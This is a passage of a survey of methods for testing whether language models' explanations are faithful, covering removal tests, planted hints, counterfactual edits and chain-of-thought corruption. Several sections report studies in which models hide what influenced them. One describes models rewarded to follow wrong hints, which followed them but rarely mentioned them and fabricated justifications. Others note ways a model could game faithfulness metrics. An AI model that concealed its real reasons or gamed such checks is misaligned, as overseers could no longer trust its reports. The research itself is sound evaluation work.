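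Delaunay tested this on five models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters that return probabilities for a fixed set of options. Some of the test prompts contained a planted rule under which either of two triggers was enough for a given answer. Either trigger alone brings the probability of that answer close to 1, so adding the other hardly changes it. Shapley-based explanations recovered 57% to 82% of these trigger pairs when computed from probabilities and 89% to 100% when computed from logits, with no extra calls to the model.

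### An early study of model size

*The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME* (2024) tests whether explanations get better or worse as models grow. Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues applied LIME to four sizes of DeBERTaV3 (a successor to BERT), from 22 to 304 million parameters. For 100 examples from each of three datasets, they removed the 10%, 30% and 50% of words that LIME ranked highest and computed comprehensiveness. They also measured how much LIME's top words overlapped with the words people had marked.

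| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, smallest model | Comprehensiveness, largest model | Overlap with people, smallest | Overlap with people, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.785 | 0.823 | – | – |
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.726 | 0.778 | 0.282 | 0.256 |
| CoS-e (commonsense questions) | 0.304 | 0.391 | 0.233 | 0.230 |

The largest model had the highest comprehensiveness on all three datasets, while agreement with people stayed roughly flat. Only the rise on CoS-e clearly exceeds chance, based on the reported standard errors. Comprehensiveness also can't exceed the model's original confidence, so a more confident model can score higher with an equally good explanation.

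Heyen and colleagues suggest that the flat agreement points to a mismatch between LIME and the models' internal processes. This doesn't follow, because a model can become more accurate by using words that no annotator would mark. Their breakdown by label is more useful. In the sentence-pair tasks, where the model decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, "neither" pairs generally scored lower than contradictions. Deleting words from two unrelated sentences usually leaves them unrelated, so even a perfect explanation would score badly on these pairs.

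The study is now mainly of historical interest because its largest model is about 1/26 the size of an 8-billion-parameter Llama and does not generate text.

### Soft masking

Newer comparisons on generative models often use *soft masking*. The evaluator keeps or blanks each token at random, with probabilities set by the explanation, instead of deleting the top-ranked words. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) describes a version in which a token with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of keeping its vector, which is otherwise set to zero. For comprehensiveness, the probabilities are reversed, so the evaluator usually blanks high-scoring tokens.

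The test then compares the model's probabilities for every possible next token before and after masking, using the Hellinger distance

H(P, Q) = (1/√2) × √[ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² ]

which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. Let D₀ be the distance when every token is blank, D the distance when high-scoring tokens tend to stay, and D′ the distance when they tend to go. Then

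soft sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀

soft comprehensiveness = D′ / D₀

and high values are good for both. Soft masking uses the whole range of scores, so an explanation that gives one word 0.9 and another 0.5 no longer counts the same as one that gives both 0.9.

Huang and Chan found a serious flaw in soft sufficiency. The test keeps more of the text when an explanation gives tokens higher scores on average, and keeping more text makes the original output easier to reproduce. The table shows the original soft sufficiency of several explanations of film-review classifications by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method, and Value Zeroing measures the effect of blanking each token in turn.

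| Explanation | Words kept on average | Soft sufficiency (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Saliency (gradients) | 21 | 0.087 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores beat almost every real method because they kept the most words. Huang and Chan's correction raises each explanation's scores to a power chosen so that all the explanations keep the same expected share of tokens. For example, suppose one explanation scores four words 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and another scores them 0.81, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.04. The first keeps two words on average and the second keeps 1.3. Squaring the first set of scores gives the second, so the two explanations get the same result after the correction. Huang and Chan repeated this for shares from 5% to 95%, with 15 random maskings each time, and took the area under the curve.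 With this correction, random scores fell to last place on the film reviews, and Value Zeroing rose from last into the top two.

The corrected results still don't give a stable ranking. Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness on the 8-billion-parameter Llama and on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral, but Huang and Chan tuned the number of model layers it used on the same metrics, separately for each dataset and model. When they deleted tokens outright and counted how often the predicted label flipped, Value Zeroing came first on Llama and attention on Mistral. The flip test covered only the three classification datasets, while the soft-masking averages also included two free-text tasks, so the difference in rankings is not due to the metric alone.

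Huang and Chan also ran a version of the test that partly addresses the gap-filling problem. An LLM that loses some tokens can normally shift its attention to others, so they prevented this by reusing the attention pattern from the original, unmasked text. On Llama, Grad-ELLM then fell from first to seventh of nine for comprehensiveness, counting the random baseline. Holding attention fixed means the test measures more directly what the tokens contributed to the original calculation, but it no longer shows how the model would behave on a text without them.

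*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) is one of the broader comparisons, covering ten explanation methods, three tasks and six generative models of up to 9 billion parameters. The paper's own method, also called Noiser, finds an amount of noise small enough to leave the model's prediction unchanged, adds it to one token at a time and measures how much the answer's probability falls. It had the highest score for every model on all three tasks. Excluding Noiser, four different methods came first across the six models on a set of simple factual prompts. On a task that tests associations such as the link between Japan and Tokyo, LIME did much better than random scores on an 8-billion-parameter Llama but worse on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen.

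Ghasemi Madani and colleagues used soft masking without Huang and Chan's correction, so differences in average score could account for some of these gaps. They also asked a larger Llama model to guess each answer from the top-ranked half of the prompt's words. It guessed correctly 51% of the time when the words were ranked by a simpler method, which blanks parts of the input one at a time, and 45% of the time when they were ranked by Noiser.

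Soft masking doesn't solve the out-of-distribution problem, because each run still sets vectors to zero. This was among the more damaging ways of removing words in Hase and colleagues' tests on BERT. Huang and Chan acknowledge that the masked inputs may differ from natural text. Averaging over 15 maskings reduces the random noise to about a quarter, but it can't remove an error that all the maskings share.

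### Natural replacements and training with gaps

Another repair is to fill each gap with a plausible word, so that the text stays fluent. Hase and colleagues tried this by having a language model such as BERT propose replacements and averaging the classifier's predictions over them. Accuracy was regularly more than 10 points below that of the best removal method. They interpret lower accuracy as a sign of more unfamiliar text, but fluent replacements could also lower accuracy by changing the correct label, as when the filler model turns "the film was great" into "the film was awful". The score now depends on the filler model as well as the classifier, and the filler may also put back the original word, in which case the test has removed nothing.

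A more thorough repair is to train the model on texts with gaps. For every example in a training batch, Hase and colleagues added a copy with most of its words removed at random. This raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 23 points and lowered accuracy on normal texts by 0.7 points on average. Explanation scores also changed a great deal. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the comprehensiveness of explanations found by one search method fell from 56 to 32 points. The two scores come from different models and need not match, but the size of the fall suggests that unfamiliar text had inflated the original score.

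Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, developed this into a full procedure for RoBERTa. During training, they leave half of each batch intact and mask a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in each example in the other half. They then compare the model's internal activity on masked test texts and on masked examples set aside earlier, to check that the test texts are no longer unusual for the model. Finally, they mask the top-ranked tokens a few at a time, recomputing the explanation after each step because a repeated fact becomes important once its other copy is masked. An explanation counts as faithful only if accuracy falls faster than under random masking.

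On 16 datasets, training on texts with gaps did not generally lower accuracy on complete texts, though it took up to about twice as many passes over the training data and was sometimes unstable on two artificial tasks. When Madsen and colleagues masked every token, the models trained with gaps matched a rule that always guesses the most common class, but the ordinary models did worse. A model with no information should match that rule, so the shortfall must have come from the masking itself.

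The procedure also separated good explanations from bad ones. On a set of film-review sentences, the area between the random curve and the explanation's curve was 52 points for leave-one-out and 12 for plain gradients. For one version that multiplies gradients by the input, the area was −4, which is worse than random.

Madsen and colleagues left LLMs that predict the next word to future work. They suggest adding a mask token during further training, or telling a chatbot that parts of the text are redacted. Further training produces a different model, whose scores provide little evidence about the original. This matters less if the developer deploys the new version, but an outside evaluator can't retrain a closed model.

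*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) goes further by making such training part of the definition of faithfulness. Under this definition, an attribution is faithful only if it predicts, within a stated tolerance, the effects of a given kind of change to the input, and if training prepared the model for that kind of change. By this standard, masking tests on a model that never trained with masks are invalid, whatever their results. This requirement seems too strict for practical use because it would rule out some informative tests.

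### The case for keeping removal tests

The main defence of removal tests is that they can compare an explanation's chosen words with random ones. Suppose that deleting an explanation's top ten words lowers the probability of the answer from 0.90 to 0.40, and deleting ten random words lowers it to 0.70. Random deletion also breaks the text, so the 0.30 difference between the two results, rather than the full drop of 0.50, roughly measures how well the explanation chose its words.

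Comparing against random deletions is imperfect because the two sets of deletions may not damage the text equally. If an explanation picks out all the verbs, deleting them leaves a stranger text than deleting random words. For this reason, Madsen and colleagues checked for unusual inputs separately under each explanation method. A random baseline also doesn't help with low scores. If the model fills in every gap, deleting the top words and deleting random words may both leave the probability at 0.95, and the test can't show whether the explanation was right.

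Many published methods fail even this comparison. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama, Huang and Chan found that all seven methods beat random scores on average for sufficiency, but three fell below random for comprehensiveness. On the smaller models, most methods did better than random only when the test kept more than half the tokens. The models may need context to do the task, or the explanations may rank the wrong words highest.

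Removal tests are more reliable when the evaluator wants to know the effect of removal itself. If deleting a passage stops a chatbot from following a malicious instruction hidden in it, the evaluator has learned something useful about that chatbot, however it reasoned. Deleting whole sentences or passages also tends to leave grammatical text, so the out-of-distribution problem is likely to be smaller than when deleting single words.

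Removal tests are less trustworthy for comparing explanation methods that also work by removal. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, a study of image models, warn that some metrics mostly measure how closely an explanation method resembles the metric. Leave-one-out finds important tokens by masking them, and Madsen and colleagues' test checks those tokens the same way, so leave-one-out's high score is partly due to this similarity.

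Hase and colleagues generated random sets of words, scored each set with the metric and kept the best, usually with a limit of 1,000 passes through the model. This search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. A method that searches for a high score will tend to find one, including by exploiting the model's odd reactions to text with words removed, so its faithfulness needs checking with a test that the search did not use.

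## How can an explanation that a model writes in words be tested?

A removal test needs a list of words to remove, and a written reason doesn't supply one. Suppose a chatbot compares two job applicants and recommends one because she "has more relevant experience". The evidence for this may be spread across several lines, and "more relevant" is a judgement that appears nowhere in the input. An evaluator could ask the model to convert its reason into a ranked list of words, but would then be testing the list instead of the reason.

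Readers also draw conclusions from what a written explanation leaves out. If the chatbot mentions only experience, readers will assume that the applicant's gender made no difference. Most tests of written explanations therefore change something that might affect the answer, measure whether it does, and check the explanation against the result.

### Planted hints

The simplest test adds a cue to the prompt that points to a particular answer. Turpin and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) describes it. The prompt either suggested an answer or included worked examples in which the right answer was always A, and the model then reasoned step by step. If its answer changed to match the cue and its reasoning didn't mention the cue, the explanation counted as unfaithful.

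In 2025 Anthropic ran the test on two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. Some hints were innocuous, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. Others were more troubling, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, which also gave the answer. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and R1 did so 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included the unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

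Anthropic then trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and coding problems, to see whether a model that relied more on its reasoning would more often report what influenced its answers. It mentioned hints more often at first, with relative increases of 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another. The rates then levelled off at 28% and 20% respectively, even with much more training.

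In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing the wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do so on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often made up a justification instead. For example, when a model was asked which of four things raises the risk of cancer and was given a hint pointing to "fish", it argued at length that fish was correct.

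A failure on this test shows that the hint changed the answer and that the reasoning left it out, provided the answer wouldn't have changed anyway. Answers can vary between runs, so the evaluator also needs to know how often the model picks the hinted answer without the hint. A pass shows only that the model reported one hint, because the test doesn't check what else influenced the answer.

Anthropic acknowledges that the set-up was contrived and that the multiple-choice questions were easy enough to answer without written reasoning. When a harder problem requires written reasoning, a model may have difficulty omitting the information it used. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates may not hold for newer ones.

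### Unfaithful or incomplete?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A language model's calculation is spread over many components working in parallel, so a few sentences can't list everything that affected the result.

They first reproduced the usual finding on three small Llama and Gemma models. When the answer switched to the hinted one, the reasoning left out the hint at least 80% of the time. They then tested these failures in two other ways. The first test replaced the reasoning with three dots, which in many settings changed more than 20% of the answers. The second made the model unlearn one reasoning step at a time and checked whether its answer changed. For the smaller Llama model, at least half of the explanations that could be tested this way passed.

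Their next argument is that a model may mention the hint if it gets more chances. They sampled 128 responses to each question and estimated the probability that at least one of k explanations mentions the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of responses that followed the hint, c is the number of those that mention it, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 2 of 20 responses mention the hint, faithful@1 is 10% and faithful@10 is 76%. With the professor hint, the Gemma model's score was close to 90% at k = 16, while the two Llama models' scores stayed below 50%. Scores for hints in metadata or visual markers hardly improved with more samples.

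This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that mentioned the hint at random 13% of the time would also reach 89% in 16 tries. Zaman and Srivastava reply that random mentions would produce similar growth for every kind of hint, but a kind that the model almost never mentions would stay near zero whether or not the mentions were random. A user also normally reads only one explanation (k = 1). Lack of space doesn't explain Anthropic's results either, since the reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that included it.

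Their strongest evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer. Then, averaging over questions,

direct effect = p(hinted prompt, original reasoning) − p(original prompt, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(original prompt, hinted reasoning) − p(original prompt, original reasoning)

where "hinted reasoning" is what the model wrote after seeing the hint. Suppose p is 0.10 with the original prompt and reasoning, 0.35 when only the prompt contains the hint, and 0.40 when only the reasoning comes from the hinted run. The direct effect is 0.25 and the indirect effect 0.30. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three models on all three datasets, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. The written steps were therefore doing some of the work.

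Whether that makes them faithful depends on the kind of faithfulness meant. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *causal* from *explanatory* faithfulness. Reasoning is causally faithful if the answer depends on it, and an explanation is explanatorily faithful if it describes how the model reached its decision. Zaman and Srivastava show that the reasoning is causally faithful to some degree. But if a model argues for answer C because a professor favoured C, and never mentions the professor, a reader still doesn't learn why it chose C. Zaman and Srivastava are right that one omission doesn't make the rest of the explanation false, but the omission is what matters to someone checking whether a model used information it shouldn't have.

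Their study also shows that hint tests are hard to score automatically. The language model that judged whether an explanation mentioned the hint had only 36% precision and 31% recall. They repeated the dots and unlearning tests on explanations that contained none of the hint's words and got the same overall findings.

### Inserted words

A test that uses a hint covers one cue that the evaluator chose. The Counterfactual Test, which Atanasova and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead inserts words into ordinary questions. An explanation fails if it doesn't mention an inserted word that changes the predicted class.

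Siegel and colleagues give two examples from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that was asked to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one example, the first sentence says that a teacher warns her students to be quiet, and the second says that she is trying to have them enjoy a field trip. Adding "exultantly" before "enjoy" changed the answer from "neutral" to "contradiction", and the explanation included the word. In the other, the first sentence describes an older man sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and the second says that the man is outdoors. Changing "the building" to "the greyish building" changed the answer from 99.8% "neutral" to 93.8% "entailment". The explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, and it did not include "greyish".

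A model can get a perfect score on this test by repeating the whole input as its explanation. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) fixed this with the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT), which checks whether explanations mention influential words more often than uninfluential ones:

CCT = Σ (Eᵢ − Ē)(Iᵢ − Ī) / √[ Σ (Eᵢ − Ē)² × Σ (Iᵢ − Ī)² ]

For each insertion i, Eᵢ is 1 if the explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 if it doesn't. Iᵢ is the word's impact, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. Ē and Ī are averages over all insertions. "Greyish" has an impact of 0.94, but the explanation doesn't mention it, which lowers the correlation.

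The CCT needs class probabilities, which the developers of closed models don't always provide. Siegel and colleagues therefore proposed the phi-CCT, which sets Iᵢ to 1 if the top answer changes and 0 otherwise. Across their experiments, it accounted for 92% of the variance in the CCT, while the original Counterfactual Test accounted for only 9%. They also proved that a model's expected score on either correlation cannot be above zero unless the words its explanations mention depend on which words mattered.

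Both correlations still depend on how long the explanations are. Suppose an evaluator makes 1,000 insertions, 50 of which change the answer, and asks the same model for long explanations and then short ones.

| Explanations | Influential words mentioned | Other words mentioned | Counterfactual Test | phi-CCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 30 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Short | 15 of 50 | 19 of 950 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

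The short explanations miss 35 of the 50 influential words, while the long ones miss 20. The short ones still have a higher phi-CCT because they mention far fewer irrelevant words. Influential words are rare, so irrelevant mentions lower the correlation more than omissions do. Siegel and colleagues saw this pattern in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, which seemed more faithful when they asked it to be concise. On one dataset, only 1.4% of the insertions changed the model's answer.

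Their alternative, F-AUROC, uses explanations of five different lengths. It plots the share of influential words mentioned against the share of other words mentioned and takes the area under the outline of the points. A score of 0.5 means that the mentions give no information about which words are influential, and 1 is perfect. The hypothetical model above would score 0.72 from its two lengths.

Siegel and colleagues applied these metrics to 75 models from 13 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using 20,000 insertions on each of three datasets. Larger models scored better within each family, and every metric rose with task accuracy. Training models to follow instructions made the length of their explanations easier to control, but did not clearly make the models better at identifying the influential words.

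The scale trend may not hold where faithfulness matters most. On these common-sense tasks, an accurate model's real reasons may be the ones people find plausible. Siegel and colleagues warn that a model could score well on these tasks and still hide reasons people would disapprove of. The test also covers only adjectives and adverbs, doesn't detect synonyms, and counts "this word is irrelevant" as a mention.

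If an explanation fails the test on one inserted word, the word affected the model's output and the explanation didn't mention it, though the word may have done so by changing how the model read the rest of the sentence. A high correlation shows that explanations tend to mention the more influential words across a whole dataset, but it doesn't show that any single explanation is faithful.

A metric that prevents one kind of gaming may still be a poor training target. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) rewards a model for mentioning a change to the prompt if the change affected its decision, and for leaving it out otherwise. If only 5% of changes had an effect, a model that never mentioned any would earn the reward 95% of the time, so the mix of training examples matters. Siegel and colleagues also warn that a model could raise its phi-CCT by writing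 explanations that mention only adjectives and adverbs.

### Corrupting the chain of thought

Other tests keep the question the same and change the model's reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) did this in four ways with a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight multiple-choice tasks.

In one test, researchers cut the model's reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the model gives the same answer with little or none of its reasoning, it probably chose the answer before writing the reasoning. In another test, a language model inserted a mistake into one sentence, and the original model continued from there. In one problem, 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of people own at least four. After the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was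 not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

The table gives results for five of the tasks. The last two columns show how often the answer changed, averaged over the points at which Lanham and colleagues cut or altered the reasoning. A higher score means the answer depended more on the reasoning.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Cutting short | Adding mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
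| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

How much the model depended on its reasoning didn't closely match how much the reasoning improved its accuracy. LogiQA had the second-highest dependence scores of the eight tasks, although reasoning raised accuracy on it by only one point.

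The remaining two tests check whether the reasoning text helps the model in ways other than through its meaning. A model might benefit from the extra computation that more tokens allow, regardless of what the tokens mean. Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with strings of dots, and accuracy did not rise above its level without reasoning. A model might also encode information in its choice of words, so they had the model paraphrase the reasoning without seeing the question. Accuracy stayed nearly the same, so such encoding probably doesn't explain the benefit of reasoning.

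If a model gives the same answer after researchers cut or corrupt its written reasoning, it didn't need that text to reach the answer. The text could still be true, since a person can make a decision first and then describe it accurately. A model that corrected an inserted mistake would also look as if it had ignored its reasoning. If the answer changes, the reasoning had an effect, but it may still omit a hint or bias that influenced the answer.

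Here, faithfulness fell with model size, whereas Siegel and colleagues found that it rose. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning first changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of the 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, models also depended less on their reasoning as they grew or the sums got easier. The two results are compatible because a larger model can answer more questions without writing out its reasoning, which lowers its causal faithfulness, and still be better at mentioning the words that influenced it. A claim that larger models are more faithful therefore means little unless it specifies the test.

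### Comparing the inputs behind the answer and the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, needs no edited prompts or search for mentions. It compares the parts of the input that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation:

1. Estimate a Shapley value for each input token's effect on the answer, using a random sample of subsets.
2. Do the same for every token of the explanation.
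3. Divide each set of values by the sum of their absolute sizes, then average over the tokens of the explanation.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the two resulting lists, which is 1 if they have the same proportions and negative if they point in opposing directions.

Suppose three words contribute 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to an answer. If they contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the explanation, the explanation scores 0.98. If they contribute 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 to the explanation, it scores 0.33.

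Parcalabescu and Frank ran CC-SHAP and seven existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. CC-SHAP took about four minutes per example. Chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral generally scored higher than the base versions, but model size made no clear difference. The existing tests disagreed widely. On one dataset of sentence pairs, the share of explanations from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that counted as faithful ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test.

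The results for GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, show one reason for the disagreement. Its answers hardly changed after edits of any kind. On the same dataset, it scored 100% on the hint test, where an unchanged answer passes, and 0% on the tests that cut or corrupted its reasoning, where an unchanged answer fails.

A high CC-SHAP score means that the answer and the explanation depended on similar parts of the input, but the explanation can still be false because the method doesn't check the explanation's content. For example, a gender-biased answer and the explanation "her gender played no part" could both depend heavily on the word "woman" in the prompt, so the pair might score well even though the explanation is false. A low score is also ambiguous, since writing a clear sentence may require parts of the prompt that choosing an answer doesn't.

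The score also depends on the attribution method. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) replaced SHAP with LIME and with a gradient method to score 428,000 explanations from two Llama models. It compared the rankings of the input tokens instead of the sizes of their contributions. For the 8-billion-parameter model on commonsense questions, the average rank correlation was 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with gradients. Explanations of correct and incorrect answers had similar scores. Training the models to prefer explanations with high scores raised the scores, including on other datasets, but the gains did not carry over from one attribution method to the other. This suggests that the models learned to match a particular method's measure of importance.

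### Editing concepts instead of words

Chatbots rarely explain their decisions in terms of single words, so *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tests whole concepts, such as an applicant's age or gender. In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and preferred the woman in 74 of 100 trials. When Matton and colleagues swapped only the genders, it preferred the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

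Their method automates this comparison:

1. A second language model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed and everything else intact.
3. The model under test answers each version 50 times.
4. The concept's *causal effect* is the average shift in the distribution of answers.
5. GPT-4o reads the explanations and counts how often they present the concept as an influence.
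6. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the causal effects and these rates.

Step 4 measures the shift using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(y) ln[P(y) / Q(y)], where Q(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question and P(y) is its probability after the edit. For the nursing question, this is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) = 0.42. Gender therefore has a sizeable effect, yet its mention rate is zero. To reduce noise, Matton and colleagues estimate the effects with a statistical model that assumes related concepts have effects of similar size across a dataset.

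On 30 questions about social stereotypes, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. The ranking is uncertain because the 90% intervals overlap heavily, and the individual cases are more informative. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks which is incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always answered that it couldn't tell because the question was ambiguous. When the men's wealth was removed from the question, it often chose the man who was asking for help, although the question was just as ambiguous. The mention of wealth apparently triggered a safety response that GPT-4o left out of its explanation.

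The method also found omissions in Claude's explanations of its answers to medical exam questions. In a case about a young woman who had collapsed, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's choice of treatment (0.32), but the explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

These edits produce natural text, which avoids many of the problems with deleting words. But the result then depends on a second model, GPT-4o, which sometimes makes errors, and on its list of concepts. Even a high score does not cover influences that GPT-4o left off the list. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that the method can also fail when concepts are correlated. For example, if an applicant's first name still suggests her gender after an edit to the pronouns, the measured effect of gender may be too small.

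### Counterfactuals that the model writes itself

A model can also explain a decision by describing what would have changed it. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) tested such claims by having the model edit its own input. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) adapted that procedure in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. The model classifies a text, makes the smallest edit that it predicts will reverse its answer, and then classifies the edited text. The explanation passes if the answer changes.

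In 2024, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* reported that Llama 2 and Mistral models were consistently faithful only on film-review sentiment. Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten newer Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1 billion to just over 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and sentence pairs. The share of edits that changed the answer had a correlation of 0.87 with model size and rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. That rate can't continue for long, since the six doublings from 1 to 64 billion parameters already add up to 72 points.

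Larger models also made more of their edits in passages that people had marked as evidence. Asking the models to identify the key evidence before editing made their explanations more plausible, since the edits matched people's markings more often, but less faithful, since a smaller share of the edits generally worked.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, reached a much less favourable conclusion by also measuring whether the edit was larger than necessary. Suppose a model rates a patient with a blood pressure of 135 as high risk, and would change its answer only if the reading were 128 or lower. If the model says that 110 would have changed its answer, it is right but gives little idea of where the threshold is. If it says 132, it is wrong, because it would still rate the patient as high risk at that reading.

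To find where each model's classifications changed, Mayne and colleagues used small tables of two to four features and had the model classify every possible combination. The income table, for example, had 80 ages and 24 levels of education, or 1,920 combinations. They then compared each edit the model proposed with the smallest edit that would have changed its classification, and measured the excess as a fraction of the largest distance in the table.

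When simply asked for a counterfactual, OpenAI's o3 always gave an edit that changed its answer, but the edits overshot by 0.16, 0.42 and 0.50 on the three tables. To raise a house's price above $1.5 million, it set every feature to its maximum in 46% of cases. When asked for the smallest possible change, o3 gave edits that changed its answer only about 40% of the time, and these overshot by 0.01 to 0.02. Across all seven models, 15% of the edits were as small as a working edit could be.

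Mayne and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for these failures. Of one Llama model's failed edits, 91% failed in all 50 rewordings of the income task. The reasoning models could compare distances almost perfectly. But in 30 samples of a DeepSeek model's reasoning, they found no attempt to predict its own answer to the edited case. Telling the model to make this prediction raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

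They found no clear link with general ability, whereas Kalyvas and colleagues found a strong one with size, probably because the studies measured different things. Kalyvas and colleagues checked that the edited text stayed close to the original, but they couldn't find the smallest working edit among all possible texts. Changing "dreadful" to "wonderful" will reverse the output of most sentiment classifiers, and writing that edit depends more on knowing English than on knowing oneself. A useful control would check whether another model's edits change the answer just as often. Without that control, a successful edit proves that the stated change works, but not that the model has special insight into its own decisions.

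### Do these tests measure faithfulness at all?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that these tests don't measure faithfulness. A faithful explanation describes the process inside the model, but the tests compare only the model's outputs under different conditions. They therefore measure *self-consistency*, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could use separate internal processes to answer and to explain, and still produce outputs that agree. Parcalabescu and Frank apply the same criticism to CC-SHAP, although they consider it a step closer to the model's internal workings.

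An experiment can establish a cause without revealing the mechanism. If swapping two applicants' genders reliably changes a model's recommendation, gender influenced it, whatever happened inside the model. An explanation that lists the influences but omits gender is then misleading about the decision. Matton and colleagues accordingly define an explanation as faithful if the concepts it presents as influential are the ones that change the answer. Applying this definition requires no access to the model's internals, so outsiders can use it on closed models.

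This reply works better for failures than for passes, because a well-controlled failure reveals a specific influence that the explanation left out, while a pass is compatible with many internal processes. The reply also covers only claims about which inputs mattered. If a model says that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the one, changing the numbers will show that both affected the total, but not whether the model carried anything. Testing that claim requires evidence from the model's internal calculation.

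## Does an explanation help to predict what the model will do?

A hint test produces evidence only when the hint changes the answer. Suppose an evaluator plants wrong hints in 1,000 questions and the model follows 350 of them. The evaluator then has 350 explanations to check. A newer model might follow only 5, too few to show whether it usually reports what influenced it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the *vanishing signal problem*. Tests that look for mistakes in a model's reasoning have the same problem, since better models make fewer mistakes. In the system card it published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had no viable tests dedicated to faithful reasoning.

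Hints still change some models' answers. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, planted six kinds of hint in two-option exam questions. The hints changed the answers of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, 35% of the time. But there are reasons for a model's answers even when no hint affects them, so evaluators also need a way to test explanations of ordinary decisions.

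### Simulatability

People often want an explanation so they know what to expect from the model next time. *Simulatability* is how well an observer who has the explanation can predict the model's behaviour. The idea comes from research with human users. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed it as a standard for explanations in 2017, and in 2020 Hase and Bansal tested whether explanations helped people predict a model's output on new inputs. Other researchers soon replaced the human observer with a language model, which made much larger tests practical.

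*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example. A user asks whether dolphins swim, and the model answers yes and explains that all aquatic animals swim. The user would then expect it to answer yes for starfish. If it answers no, the explanation has given the user a wrong idea of how the model behaves.

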